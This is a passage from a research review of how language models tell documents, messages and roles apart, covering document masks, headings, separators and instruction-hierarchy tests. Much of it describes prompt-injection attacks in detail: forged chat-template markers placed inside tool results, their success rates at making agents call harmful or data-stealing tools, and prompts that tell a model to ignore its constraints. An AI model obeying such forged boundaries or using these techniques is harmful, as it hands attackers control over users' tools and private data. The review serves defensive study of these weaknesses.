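The mask improved every result in the table except summarization, which fell by 0.37 points. Ding and colleagues don't explain the fall, which could be chance because they trained only one model per condition. The average score on the reading tests improved, and most of those tests put five worked examples in the prompt, as the summarization test did. This is some evidence against the explanation that such prompts are hard for a model that had never attended across documents. Keeping documents whole raised the score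 for following the context by 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the mask.

Both groups measured perplexity on one document at a time. A masked model is trained entirely under that condition, while an unmasked model usually has other documents in its context during pretraining. The perplexity figures therefore measure how well each model continues a clean text, but not how well it ignores an unrelated text placed in front.

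### When the earlier document is useful

A mask removes useful context along with irrelevant text, and Kim and colleagues found that its benefit depended on the training data. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of real web text, passing over the same data several times. Masking helped when sequences held only real documents in random order, as in the two 2024 studies. They then had a larger model rewrite each document in the style of an encyclopedia and shuffled the rewrites into the data. With the rewrites included, the effect of masking was within noise.

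Their earlier trials used real documents that were more closely related, such as a news collection built for summarizing several articles together. Turning the mask off brought a large benefit, but only when training repeated the data. It is unclear why repetition matters. One possibility is that the model has little left to learn from a repeated document on its own, but can still learn from how it relates to its neighbours.

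Kim and colleagues then built "megadocs" by placing all the rewrites of a document next to each other, followed by the original. They used no mask but kept an end-of-text token between the pieces. With 32 rewrites per document, the resulting model predicted ordinary web text about as well as a model trained on 1.64 times as much real data would have. Shuffling the same rewrites, also without a mask, gave a factor of 1.48, so the difference reflects order rather than masking. The improvement also held for short documents, so it didn't come only from learning to handle long ones.

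What a model learns about the end-of-text token should therefore depend on what usually follows it. For Qwen, that is an unrelated document, but in a megadoc the next text is usually another version of the one before it, so attending to the earlier text should still help the model predict what comes next. This is an inference from the training setup, as Kim and colleagues did not examine the token itself, but it suggests that the same token could lead one model to disregard the earlier text and another to expect a new version of it.

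### What developers do

Developers' use of document masks varies about as much as the experimental results. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) quotes several of their statements. Meta reported that document masks had "limited impact" in the standard pretraining of Llama 3 but were "important in continued pre-training on very long sequences". DeepSeek packed documents together for DeepSeek-V3 without masking attention between them. The Allen Institute for AI's published training scripts for Olmo 3 use no document mask in the main stages, where sequences are 8,192 tokens long, but turn one on when the length rises to 65,536.

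Trillion Labs' *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes deliberately letting documents attend to each other during training. The company wanted a model that was good at Korean, but it had far more English text, and Korean made up about a tenth of the two trillion training tokens. It packed documents in different languages into the same sequence, hoping that knowledge would transfer from English even when the documents weren't translations of each other or about the same topic. The model did well on Korean benchmarks, but the report doesn't isolate the effect of attention between documents. Its ablations, which change one factor at a time, cover data quality, data diversity and vocabulary size.

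Reflection took the opposite approach with Beam. In pretraining, it used the mask on sequences of 16,000 tokens and cut long documents at new random points on each pass through the data. In the next phase, which extended the model's context, it kept the mask, filtered out documents too long for a sequence and packed the rest whole.

Developers disagree about whether training with a document mask is standard. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training without one was standard, while Trillion Labs wrote a year later that training pipelines typically use one. Practice may have changed, or the two groups may have had different software in mind. Either way, current models can differ in whether pretraining required them to disregard earlier documents.

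### Headings and other announcements

Documents also have internal boundaries, which authors usually mark with a chapter heading or section title. Freeburg tested whether language models use these headings and whether it matters how they are written. Freeburg made up to three versions of each of 21 books, which included both narratives and works of argument. In the first version, headings were in Markdown, which puts number signs before a heading. In the second, the same words appeared on their own line without the signs. In the third, the headings were deleted. Freeburg made the third version only for the 12 books whose headings were bare labels such as "Chapter IV", because deleting a descriptive title would also have removed information.

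Five base models then assigned probabilities to passages of ordinary prose. The passages were identical in every version, so any difference had to come from the text before them. The models scored each passage twice, once with 768 tokens of preceding text and once with 7,936, to measure how much the longer context helped. Prediction difficulty is given in millinats per byte. A millinat is a thousandth of a nat, the unit of prediction loss under natural logarithms.

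| Model | Added difficulty when the heading is deleted | Change in the benefit of long context when only the notation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | +0.47 (0.16 to 0.77) | +0.04 (−0.08 to 0.16) |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | +0.22 (0.02 to 0.44) | +0.05 (−0.09 to 0.20) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | +0.57 (0.20 to 1.01) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.11) |
| Olmo 3, 7.3 billion | +0.58 (0.29 to 0.85) | −0.07 (−0.18 to 0.04) |
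| Qwen3, 8.2 billion | +0.46 (0.12 to 0.88) | −0.15 (−0.32 to 0.01) |

The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. Deleting the heading made the prose harder to predict for every model. Changing the heading's notation had no clear effect on the benefit of long context, or on how hard the prose was to predict in these five models. Prose without headings was also harder to predict for a sixth model, SmolLM3-3B, but that model predicted slightly better when the headings had no number signs.

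The effects of deleting a heading are small. A loss increase of 0.47 millinats per byte over a passage of 1,500 bytes, roughly the length Freeburg used, adds up to 0.7 nats, which makes that exact passage about half as probable. Moving from the short context to the long one, which added 7,168 tokens of the book, lowered the loss by 19 to 24 millinats per byte. A heading lowered it by roughly 1 to 3 percent as much.

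Deleting chapter headings has its largest effect on prediction right after the chapter boundary. Freeburg ran the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model over all of *Moby-Dick*. Without the headings, the model's loss rose by 33.5 millinats per byte over the first 16 tokens of a chapter, 8.5 over the next 48, and 3.0 from there to the 256th token. After about a thousand tokens there was no measurable increase. A second book showed the same pattern with a larger initial increase. The heading seems to help the model adjust to a new chapter until it has read enough of the text to predict equally well without it.

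Freeburg ran two further tests of whether models make up for a missing heading. If models did so by drawing on more distant text, the longer context should have become more useful after the deletion. This clearly happened only for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the three larger ones showed no reliable change. In the second test, models continued the text at 31 points where a heading had been removed. When the software always picked the most probable token, most continuations fell into repetition, so the near-absence of new headings is weak evidence that models don't restore them. Freeburg also tried random sampling on the two smallest models. The resulting text was fluent, and only one of the 62 continuations contained anything that resembled a heading, which was a numbered endnote.

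One independent researcher did this work, on base models of at most 8.2 billion parameters. A possible confound is that the models partly memorized famous public-domain books, headings included, so deleting a heading would disturb that memory as well as remove a cue. The study tested finished models, so it can't show why they came to use headings. Freeburg suspects the reason is that headings in narrative mark boundaries so reliably, and proposes training models on books with and without headings, but has not run that experiment.

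### Documents pasted together at use time

An agent that answers a question from three web pages receives the pages and the user's request in one stream, with no mask separating any of them. None of these experiments measured how well a model keeps such pages apart, so we can only infer how their results apply to this case.

A model pretrained with document masks has never had to ignore one document while continuing another. Each document in pretraining also began with no other text in context, whereas a pasted page follows a system message, a question and perhaps other pages. The model might therefore be more likely to treat the page as a continuation of the current document than as a new one. It would have to learn to separate the two during later training on conversations and tool results.

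A model pretrained without masks between documents has practised separating them, but under different conditions from those an agent faces. Neighbouring documents in pretraining were usually chosen at random, so the model could do well by ignoring nearly everything before the boundary. An agent often can't do that, because it has to combine the pages it reads with each other and with the question. The end-of-text token that separated documents in pretraining is usually missing too. Chat templates mark the ends of turns, but several pages inside a single tool result may have only a title or a blank line between them.

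Unmasked training isn't necessarily safer. Zhao and colleagues report that models trained without a mask became more robust to irrelevant text when their training sequences held related documents, so models may not learn to ignore irrelevant text from being trained on randomly combined documents. Masked training also didn't stop models from using separate pieces of text together. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, their masked model was better at learning a classification task from examples in the prompt than the unmasked model trained on related documents.

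Freeburg's results bear more directly on forged boundaries. A line of ordinary text changed what a model predicted next, and its notation hardly mattered. Anyone who writes a web page can write such a line. If the same holds for the boundaries between messages, a lookalike marker might work without copying the real one exactly. But the results for chapter headings may not carry over, because predicting the next paragraph of a novel differs from deciding whose instructions to obey. A direct test would be to pretrain two models that differ only in the document mask, give both the same conversational training, and compare how often a forged boundary inside a pasted page misleads them.

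## Behavioural experiments that vary one cue at a time

A behavioural experiment keeps most of the prompt fixed and changes one cue, such as a marker or the order of two messages, to see how the output changes. Anyone with access to a finished model can run one, whereas few groups can pretrain two large models just to compare them. The results vary by model and task, but they show that reserved markers are only one of the cues that matter, and that content or order can override them.

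### Why an ordinary test leaves the cue unknown

A typical test of the instruction hierarchy puts one instruction in the system message and a conflicting one in the user's message, then counts how often the model follows the system message. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) point out that changing an instruction's source changes its position, role and label at once. A model could follow a system prompt because it opens the conversation, because of its role, or because its wording resembles a policy. Tests of prompt injection have a similar problem. The hostile text is always in the user's message or a tool result, so a model that recognizes hostile wording scores as well as one that reads the role.

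Wang and colleagues showed that a good score can be misleading. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data designed to teach the instruction hierarchy, then gave it system messages that told it to refuse certain requests, and user messages that made those requests. One system message, for example, told a financial assistant not to recommend specific investments. The researchers also added a sentence telling the model to ignore its constraints, either in the user's message or at the end of the system message.

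| Where the added sentence appeared | Refusals before fine-tuning | Refusals after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | 100% | 99.8% |
| System message | 74% | 99.2% |

An ordinary test would cover only the first row, where the fine-tuned model does almost perfectly. In the second row, the sentence has the developer's authority but contradicts the rest of the system message, so no single refusal rate is correct. Still, a model that tracks roles should respond differently in the two cases. The original model did to some extent, but the fine-tuned model hardly did, and may simply have learned to refuse when it saw that kind of sentence. The test was small, with 50 prompts and ten replies to each.

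### Asking a model who said what

Edelman and colleagues separated the question of who wrote a passage from that of whom to obey. In their "Who Said What" test, the model receives a finished conversation. The researchers pick a snippet of a few tokens that appears only once in it, then add a user message asking whether the message containing the snippet was a tool result. They compare the scores the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as its next token and check whether the higher-scoring answer is correct. The model doesn't have to carry out a task or resolve a conflict.

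One condition tests misleading content. The researchers took ordinary conversations in which an assistant used tools, merged several consecutive messages into one, and removed the markers between them. Text a user originally wrote could then appear in the middle of a tool result. The question is about a snippet from the merged message. The reserved markers determine the correct answer, but the content suggests a different one.

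The other condition tests forged structure. The researchers filled every message with random web text, so that the content did not indicate who sent it. Inside a message, they surrounded some of this text with lookalike markers and a false role name. They tried several styles of lookalike marker on each model and reported the style that misled that model most.

Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong about misleading content, but forged structure misled it. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes on misleading content than on forged structure. If a test had used only one of these conditions, the ranking of the two models would therefore have depended on which one it used. Forged structure also looks stronger in this comparison because its reported results are for the most effective marker style, while the content condition had no similar selection.

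Edelman and colleagues caution that the results appear sensitive to the wording of the question. The tested models that resisted one kind of cue seemed more vulnerable to the other, but the researchers think this relationship is weaker than it looks. They also don't claim that any model uses the same mixture of cues in every context.

They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-27B against misleading content and another against forged markers, then tested both on forgeries and question wordings that neither had seen in training. The table shows how often each version named the source correctly.

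| Test condition | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Lookalikes of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Lookalikes in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

A model that guessed would be right about half the time, so a score of zero means the misleading cue reliably reversed the answer. The copy trained against forged markers did more than memorize a list, because it also rejected lookalikes of Qwen's own markers, which were not included in that training.

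### Two conflicting lines in one message or two

Laddha and colleagues studied which instruction a model obeys, rather than whom it names as the author. Their benchmark, WhoWins, contains 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and two to five conflicting instructions. In one, the task is to write a data file, and each instruction requires a different style of capitals and underscores in the field names. The researchers kept the text of each instruction fixed and changed only how it reached the model.

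The study covered 14 open-weight models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters from three families: Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The Qwen models ran both with and without reasoning before the answer, for a total of 26 configurations. Programs scored the 1,887,356 replies, so no other model's judgment affected the results. The main figures cover "decided" replies, which clearly followed one of the conflicting instructions.

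The boundary experiment gives the model two conflicting instructions, one from the user and one from a saved memory note. In one scenario, the model has to write values to a configuration file. The user wants the values in backticks, but the note contains an instruction to use straight double quotes. One layout puts both instructions and the task in a single user message, and the other puts each of the three in its own user message. The researchers ran both layouts with the two instructions in either order. The layouts differ in the reserved markers and role names between the parts, but not in rank, because every message has the role "user".

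The table shows how often the line that came first won, for configurations that include the highest and lowest figures in each layout.

| Model | Reasoning | First line wins, one message | First line wins, separate messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | On | 72.4% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Off | 84.6% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | On | 94.7% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | On | 79.6% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Off | 90.1% | 56.7% |
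| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | On | 84.5% | 36.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | On | 75.1% | 53.2% |

When the lines were in one message, the model followed the first line in most decided replies in all 26 configurations. When they were in separate messages, the first line's share fell by 20 to 61 percentage points, and in 16 configurations the model followed the later line more often. The words, their order and their role are the same in both layouts, so the message boundaries change which instruction the model follows. This may be because a later message often revises an earlier one, whereas the lines of a single message normally belong to one request.

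Separating the messages also separates both lines from the task, so this experiment can't show which boundary matters. Another result suggests that the first line's advantage inside a message doesn't depend on the task being in the same message. Laddha and colleagues put two conflicting lines in the system message, one labelled as the operator's policy and the other as a repository's configuration, and put the task elsewhere. Only 11 to 36 percent of decided replies followed the second line.

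The position of the task has its own effect. Qwen3-14B without reasoning followed the later of two conflicting lines 75 percent of the time when both arrived in separate messages before the task, and 96 percent of the time when the later line came after the task. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the model may treat a line after the task as a correction to it.

Forged boundaries are usually understood as a way to claim a higher role, but they might also help an attacker who stays in the same role. In these results, a real boundary changed which side won even though both sides had the same role. If a model treats a lookalike marker as real, splitting one message in two might therefore help an attacker's later line win. Laddha and colleagues used only real boundaries, so their experiment doesn't test this.

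### The system role against a written label

Laddha and colleagues tested how much the system role itself adds by sending the operator's instruction in two ways. The first put it in the system message, or in the developer message for gpt-oss, whose system message holds fixed settings. The second put the same text in a user message, under the same label describing it as the operator's policy. In both cases, a conflicting line from the user, a tool result or a memory note followed in a separate message.

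If models relied on roles as the instruction hierarchy requires, the operator's line should take precedence more often in the real system message than as labelled user text. The table gives the difference in percentage points. A negative number means that the line took precedence less often in the system message.

| Task | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a tool or write a file | −49 to −6 | −30 to −9 | −14 to −11 |
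| Order steps, or decide whether to refuse | −29 to 0 | −27 to 0 | +19 to +26 |
| Format an answer | −4 to +3 | −4 to +13 | +11 to +14 |

In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the real system role was a disadvantage in every configuration, possibly because chat templates put tool definitions in the system or developer turn. The operator's line then sits next to those definitions, whereas the labelled version comes after them. The formatting tasks had no tools of their own and showed no clear disadvantage in any configuration. But tool definitions can't be the whole explanation, because the ordering and refusal tasks also offered tools, and the real role helped gpt-oss considerably in those.

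Position also interacts with role. When Laddha and colleagues put the operator's line last, the two gpt-oss models followed it about 88 percent of the time in a developer message, but only 54 and 63 percent of the time as labelled text in a user message. Qwen 3 followed the operator 20 to 48 percentage points more often when the real system message came last instead of first. The researchers couldn't test this on Qwen 3.5 because its template rejects a system message that isn't first.

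In a separate experiment that always put the operator's line first, Qwen 3 followed that line over later ones in 6 to 17 percent of decided replies, Qwen 3.5 in 12 to 42 percent, and the two gpt-oss models in 63 and 76 percent. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system, developer and user messages in that order, which may explain the difference, although the families also use different chat formats. Some of the gap arises because the gpt-oss models often asked a question instead of acting, and Laddha and colleagues leave those replies out of these percentages. When those replies are included as failures to follow the operator, the rate is 35 percent for the smaller gpt-oss model and 51 percent for the larger one.

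Most of the instructions were single lines that an AI model wrote for the benchmark. In a smaller set of 50 scenarios, the researchers embedded the lines in realistic prompts, files and notes. The operator's share then fell by 15 and 30 points on the gpt-oss models, while on Qwen it rose in some cases and fell in others. How reliably a model follows a system message therefore seems to depend on the surrounding text as well as on the model.

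### How Wang and colleagues exposed two shortcuts

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model that came to identify roles by the type of task and, after further training, by closeness to the start of the input. To find these shortcuts, they needed tests in which the cause of a failure was clear. In most chat applications, users may give instructions of their own, so a model that obeys the wrong instruction may have confused the roles or may just not have noticed that the instructions conflicted. They therefore used a setting in which the system message contains only instructions and the user's message only material to apply them to. They trained the model on harmless examples and tested it on hostile ones, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing hostile wording.

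The researchers found the task shortcut by examining the model's failures on attacks that should have been easy to resist. In one attack, the system message contained an instruction to check for a password, and the user message contained a request for a grammar check. The model checked the grammar, a task similar to those in the system messages it was trained on. This suggested that the model recognized certain tasks as instructions wherever they appeared. The researchers then developed the swap test, which keeps each task the same and changes only the role it appears in.

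Training on swapped examples raised the model's resistance to system prompt extraction attacks from 33 to 96 percent on one dataset. On another dataset, where the attacks try to make the model grant access without the password, resistance rose from 33 to 72 percent. The shortcut had therefore caused many failures that an ordinary test would have recorded without explaining.

The tests of whether closeness to the start matters ruled out other explanations one at a time. General sentences placed before the main instruction made the model fail, but the same sentences placed after it had a much smaller effect, so extra text alone was not the cause. Replacing the sentences with empty tokens ruled out their meaning as the cause, and changing only the position numbers ruled out the added length.

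For these tests they used an attack meant to make the model begin its answer with a particular word, so they could compare that word's score with the scores of "Yes" and "No". The model became less resistant to the attack in all three versions, which is strong evidence that distance itself was a cue. Their remedy is to leave a gap in the position numbers between the system's text and the user's, which gives the model a different positional cue.

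Not all language models prefer early text, however. In experiments by Laddha and colleagues, Qwen 3 usually followed a later message over an operator's line at the start. The examples that Wang and colleagues used for fine-tuning always put the instruction to follow before the text to treat as material, even after the swap, so position was a reliable cue. A model with a different training history can learn to favour the latest message instead.

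### Separators between examples and documents

Many boundaries inside a prompt have no reserved marker. A user who gives a model several solved examples before a question has to choose a separator. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tested 30 punctuation marks and other non-alphanumeric characters as separators, without changing the examples or the question. The table shows the effect on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models.

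| Model | Highest score | Lowest score | Average over 30 separators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (new line) | 33.7% (ampersand) | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (exclamation mark) | 30.8% (question mark) | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (exclamation mark) | 41.5% (number sign) | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (exclamation mark) | 64.2% (closing parenthesis) | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (at sign) | 33.0% (question mark) | 69.3% |

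Comparing the best of 30 separators with the worst makes the effect look larger than it would be for most choices. GPT-4o's average score is much closer to its highest than to its lowest, so a few bad separators account for much of the gap. These models are also old. Still, changing one character shifted scores by as much as 16 to 46 points, depending on the model, which shows that an ordinary separator can strongly affect performance.

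Su and colleagues looked for the reason with a simpler task, in which the prompt lists key-value pairs and the model has to return the value for one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0 to 95 percent depending on the separator. A score for how much the model relied on the correct key, relative to the other keys, was 25 percent higher with a new line than with a space. A good separator seems to help the model find the right entry.

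This does not necessarily contradict Freeburg's finding that the notation of a chapter heading hardly affects prediction, because Freeburg measured how well a model predicted ordinary prose, averaged over a long passage, while Su and colleagues measured whether it gave the right answer. A heading also contains words that mark a new chapter, whereas an isolated ampersand could be either a separator or part of the text. *Think in Sentences* (2026) placed delimiters between sentences and similarly found that symbols that looked like tags worked better than ordinary words such as "and", presumably because the model can't easily tell whether a word is a delimiter or content.

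Telling the model which separator to expect can help. When Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt to name the separator, average scores rose by 1.5 to 27.9 percentage points across three models and three exams. The line also said that the text contained multiple-choice questions with answers, so naming the separator may not explain the whole improvement. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026), naming the separator made no difference when models had to count the items in a list. The models were also better at tagging each item than at counting the items, which suggests that many counting errors arose after the model had found the boundaries.

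The same problem complicates tests with many documents in one prompt. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 16 models collections of items such as film reviews and asked for a total, such as the number of positive reviews. They used only items that every model had judged correctly on its own. Performance declined slightly with 20 to 100 items, and at 2,000 every model gave the right total less than 20 percent of the time. The number of items hurt performance more than the length of the prompt did, and shuffling the items changed little.

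To see where the errors came from, Chen and colleagues also asked models to number and judge each item before giving the total. In some replies, the numbering didn't run from one to the last item, as would happen if a model skipped or merged documents. In others, the model misjudged individual items or added up correct judgments wrongly. The fall in performance therefore doesn't directly measure how well models keep documents apart.

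### Comments typed below pasted text

A more direct test uses text that a user pastes into a message. The user might ask for an edit, paste a paragraph and then type a remark underneath that isn't meant to be part of the paragraph. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) measured how often models included the remark in the edited text. They built 300 such requests and tested 20 models on matched versions of each. They used a version without any remark as a control, to avoid counting content the model would have written anyway.

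In one case, the remark was "I barely slept last night", and DeepSeek V4 Pro added a sleepless night to the revised question it returned. The table gives the share of edited texts that included the remark. The first four result columns use the same casual remark, and the last uses one that suits the pasted text, such as a code comment after code.

| Model | On the next line | After a blank line | Outside markers | Outside markers, with an instruction | Remark that fits, on the next line |
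|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 32.0% | 36.7% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 32.3% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7% | 11.7% | 7.3% | 0.3% | 25.0% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 66.7% | 72.3% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 60.0% |

A blank line didn't significantly reduce the error in any of the 20 models, and it increased the error in three. Ordinary-text markers around the pasted text significantly reduced the error in 19. So ordinary tokens can work as boundaries if they are explicit enough. Developers can use such markers to set off a document, but the same effect may also help explain why models can treat lookalike markers as real ones.

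Remarks that suited the pasted text raised the error in 19 of the 20 models, and the increase was significant in 17. So content influenced where the models placed the boundary, as it did in "Who Said What", although here nobody was trying to deceive them. The comparison is imperfect because the remarks that suited the text also differed in meaning from the casual ones. For example, a person might reasonably read a code comment directly below some code as part of the program.

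The instruction in the fifth column was to leave out any text outside the markers. With the markers and the remark unchanged, it reduced GPT-5.6-sol's error rate from 11.7 percent to zero. The model could evidently locate the boundary in the cases it had got wrong, but had failed to use it as the user intended.

### Misreading the source or ignoring the ranking

A similar ambiguity affects any test that counts how often a model obeys an instruction without authority. The model may have misread who sent the instruction, or it may have identified the sender correctly and obeyed anyway. Let m be the probability that the model misreads the source, p the probability that it obeys after misreading it, and q the probability that it obeys after reading it correctly. The rate that the test observes is

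a = m·p + (1 − m)·q

Suppose a model obeys an instruction 60 percent of the time. It might misread the instruction's source in 60 percent of cases and obey only in those cases, or it might identify the source correctly every time and still obey 60 percent of the time. Clearer boundaries could help only in the first case. In the second, the model would need to learn whom to obey.

Researchers can estimate p by having the real user make the same request, and m by asking the model who sent the passage. Edelman and colleagues put that question to Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, using tool results that were either clean or contained an injection that had fooled the model. Across 1,000 conversations per condition, both models misattributed every injected passage and none of the clean tool results. This fits the view that the models obeyed because they had misread the source, but the experiment only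 observed misattribution and obedience together, so it can't show which caused the other.

Text in the prompt can also influence a model's answer about where a passage came from. When the injected passage included an instruction about how to answer questions about its source, Gemma misattributed almost none of the passages and Qwen only a quarter. Edelman and colleagues report that these injections still worked on both models. A correct answer therefore didn't show that the model had treated the passage as tool output when deciding what to do. Role probes, which use a model's internal activations instead of its answers, still flagged all of these injections.

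Laddha and colleagues took the opposite approach and tested only whether models follow a ranking. They wrote a priority number beside each instruction and told the model that the lower number takes precedence, so it didn't need to infer who had sent anything. The smallest Qwen 3.5 model, without reasoning, followed the rule in 51 percent of decided replies, which is about chance. Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning followed it in 98.5 percent of decided replies, but only 87 percent of all usable ones. Even a model that always identified the source correctly would therefore make some errors in applying a ranking, especially if it was small.

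The replies rarely help to tell the explanations apart. The researchers' keyword search found that at most 2.9 percent of decided replies to two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged. Even without a conflict, most configurations carried out an instruction from the user more often than the same instruction in a tool result, so a preference for the user's instruction doesn't have to come from comparing the two sources.

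Direct questions can also miss information in a model's internal processing. *Right Reset* (2026) studied text made by joining records on similar topics and removing every visible boundary between them. Its method deletes everything before a possible boundary and measures how much the model's internal processing of the following text changes. A small change suggests that a new record starts there. The method recovered 47.7 percent of the records, while a model of similar size that was asked to divide the text recovered 3.1 percent.

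## Experiments that keep the text and change the tokens

Adding a marker to a prompt usually changes both the text and the token ids. *ChatInject* (2025) reports that an injected instruction works much better inside an imitation of the model's own chat template, but this doesn't show whether the model responds to the markers' text or to their reserved token ids. Zhan and colleagues separated the two by giving models the same text in different encodings. Most of the forged markers' effect came from the reserved ids in three of the four model families they tested, but from the text in Qwen3-8B.

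### Three encodings of one forged boundary

The main test uses InjecAgent, a benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools. Each case has a user's task, a set of tools and a simulated tool result in which an attacker has planted an instruction to call some other tool. In "direct harm" cases that tool does something harmful, and in "data stealing" cases the attacker wants the user's private data. Zhan and colleagues surrounded the instruction with forged boundaries, so that the tool result seemed to end and a system message to begin. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the model's next output calls the attacker's tool.

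The researchers ran each case in several versions:

| Condition | Text | Forged markers | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | Same | Reserved ids | None |
| Split | Same | Ordinary tokens | 7 to 33, from splitting the markers |
| Matched | Same | Reserved ids | As many as in Split, from splitting ordinary words |
| Plaintext | Role labels in plain words | None | Not matched |

A model receives the Reserved version under default tokenizer settings and the Split version if the operator turns on the option that splits special tokens.

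Any difference between Reserved and Split could have two causes. Splitting the markers removes their reserved ids, but it also lengthens the prompt, by 31 to 33 tokens on Llama-3.1, and an unusual token sequence can change a model's behaviour even when the text is the same. The Matched condition controls for this by keeping the reserved ids and breaking up ordinary words in the tool result until the prompt is as long as in Split. The tokenizer would never normally break words up this way, and if that disrupts the model, it weakens the attack under Matched and makes the measured effect of the reserved ids smaller.

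The identity gap is the difference in attack success rate (ASR) between these two conditions:

Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split)

For Llama-3.1-8B on direct harm, the attack succeeded in 97.8 percent of 400 cases with the reserved ids and 39.7 percent without them. The rate under Reserved was 98.2 percent, so the extra tokens alone made almost no difference.

### Results in four model families

The table gives attack success rates in percent and the identity gap in percentage points.

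| Attack | Model | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | Qwen3-8B | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Direct harm | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Direct harm | GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| Direct harm | Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Data stealing | Qwen3-8B | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
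| Data stealing | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| Data stealing | GLM-4.5 | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Data stealing | Seed-OSS-36B | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |

The forged template's advantage over plain role labels has three parts:

Reserved − Plaintext = (Reserved − Matched) + Δ + (Split − Plaintext)

The first part is how much the extra tokens reduce the attack's success, the second is how much the reserved ids increase it, and the third is how much the template's text adds without those ids. For direct harm on Qwen3-8B, this gives 64.4 = 1.4 + 8.1 + 54.9, so the text accounts for most of the advantage. On Llama-3.1 it gives 46.6 = 0.4 + 58.1 − 11.9, so the template's text made the attack less successful than plain labels unless the markers had their reserved ids.

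Small spelling changes confirm the difference. Capitalizing one letter in each split marker lowered the attack's success by 39 points on Qwen3-8B but changed it by less than 10 points on the other models. As forged markers in ordinary tokens more closely resembled the real ones, they worked better on Qwen3-8B and worse on Llama-3.1.

Ye and colleagues report that writing style outweighs role tags when the two conflict. Style can't explain the identity gap, because it is the same in both encodings. System and user roles both outrank a tool result, and when the researchers replaced "system" with "user" in the forged header, the gap changed by less than three points on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1. On GLM-4.5, the same change reduced the gap from 59 to 34 points, because a forged user turn in ordinary tokens was a much more effective attack than a forged system turn.

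The large gaps are robust. Zhan and colleagues repeated each test three to five times and counted a gap as established only if it was statistically significant in every run. They also placed the extra tokens right next to the markers, to check whether disruption at that point was weakening the attack under Split. The gap on Llama-3.1 fell as low as 44 points on direct harm but remained large, and the other large gaps hardly changed.

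The Qwen3-8B gap on direct harm is less stable. In two further samples of 400 cases, it was 4.9 and 6.9 points, and neither was significant in every run. A test on all 510 cases in the benchmark established a gap of 7.1 points. The gap also depended on the forged text. The researchers tried two alternative versions, and one gave no gap while the other gave 18.8 points. The larger Qwen3-32B had a gap of 18 points with the original text.

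### When the model answers without reasoning

Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues turned this off, the identity gap on direct harm grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. A separate experiment that ran both settings together gave similar results:

| Attack | Condition | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | Matched | 83.5% | 85.5% |
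| Direct harm | Split | 74.7% | 35.7% |
| Data stealing | Matched | 89.9% | 94.9% |
| Data stealing | Split | 89.5% | 68.7% |

Without reasoning, the attack worked at least as well as before when it used reserved ids, but lost much of its strength when it didn't. On direct harm, the share of Split outputs with no tool call rose from 25 to 64 percent, which accounts for the whole fall in success.

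The researchers' explanation is that a reserved marker signals a new turn directly, whereas a model that sees only ordinary tokens has to infer from the text that a new turn has begun. Qwen3-8B seems to do this while reasoning. Turning reasoning off shows that it contributes to the attack's success under Split, but doesn't show which step matters.

Turning reasoning off also widened the gap on Qwen3-32B, from 17.6 to 34.7 points. On GLM-4.5, attacks without reserved ids lost 60 to 99 percent of their success, compared with 5 to 16 percent for attacks with them. The gap barely changed on GLM-4.5 because the success rate under Split was already about 12 percent and couldn't fall much further.

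### Two tests that seemed to show little effect

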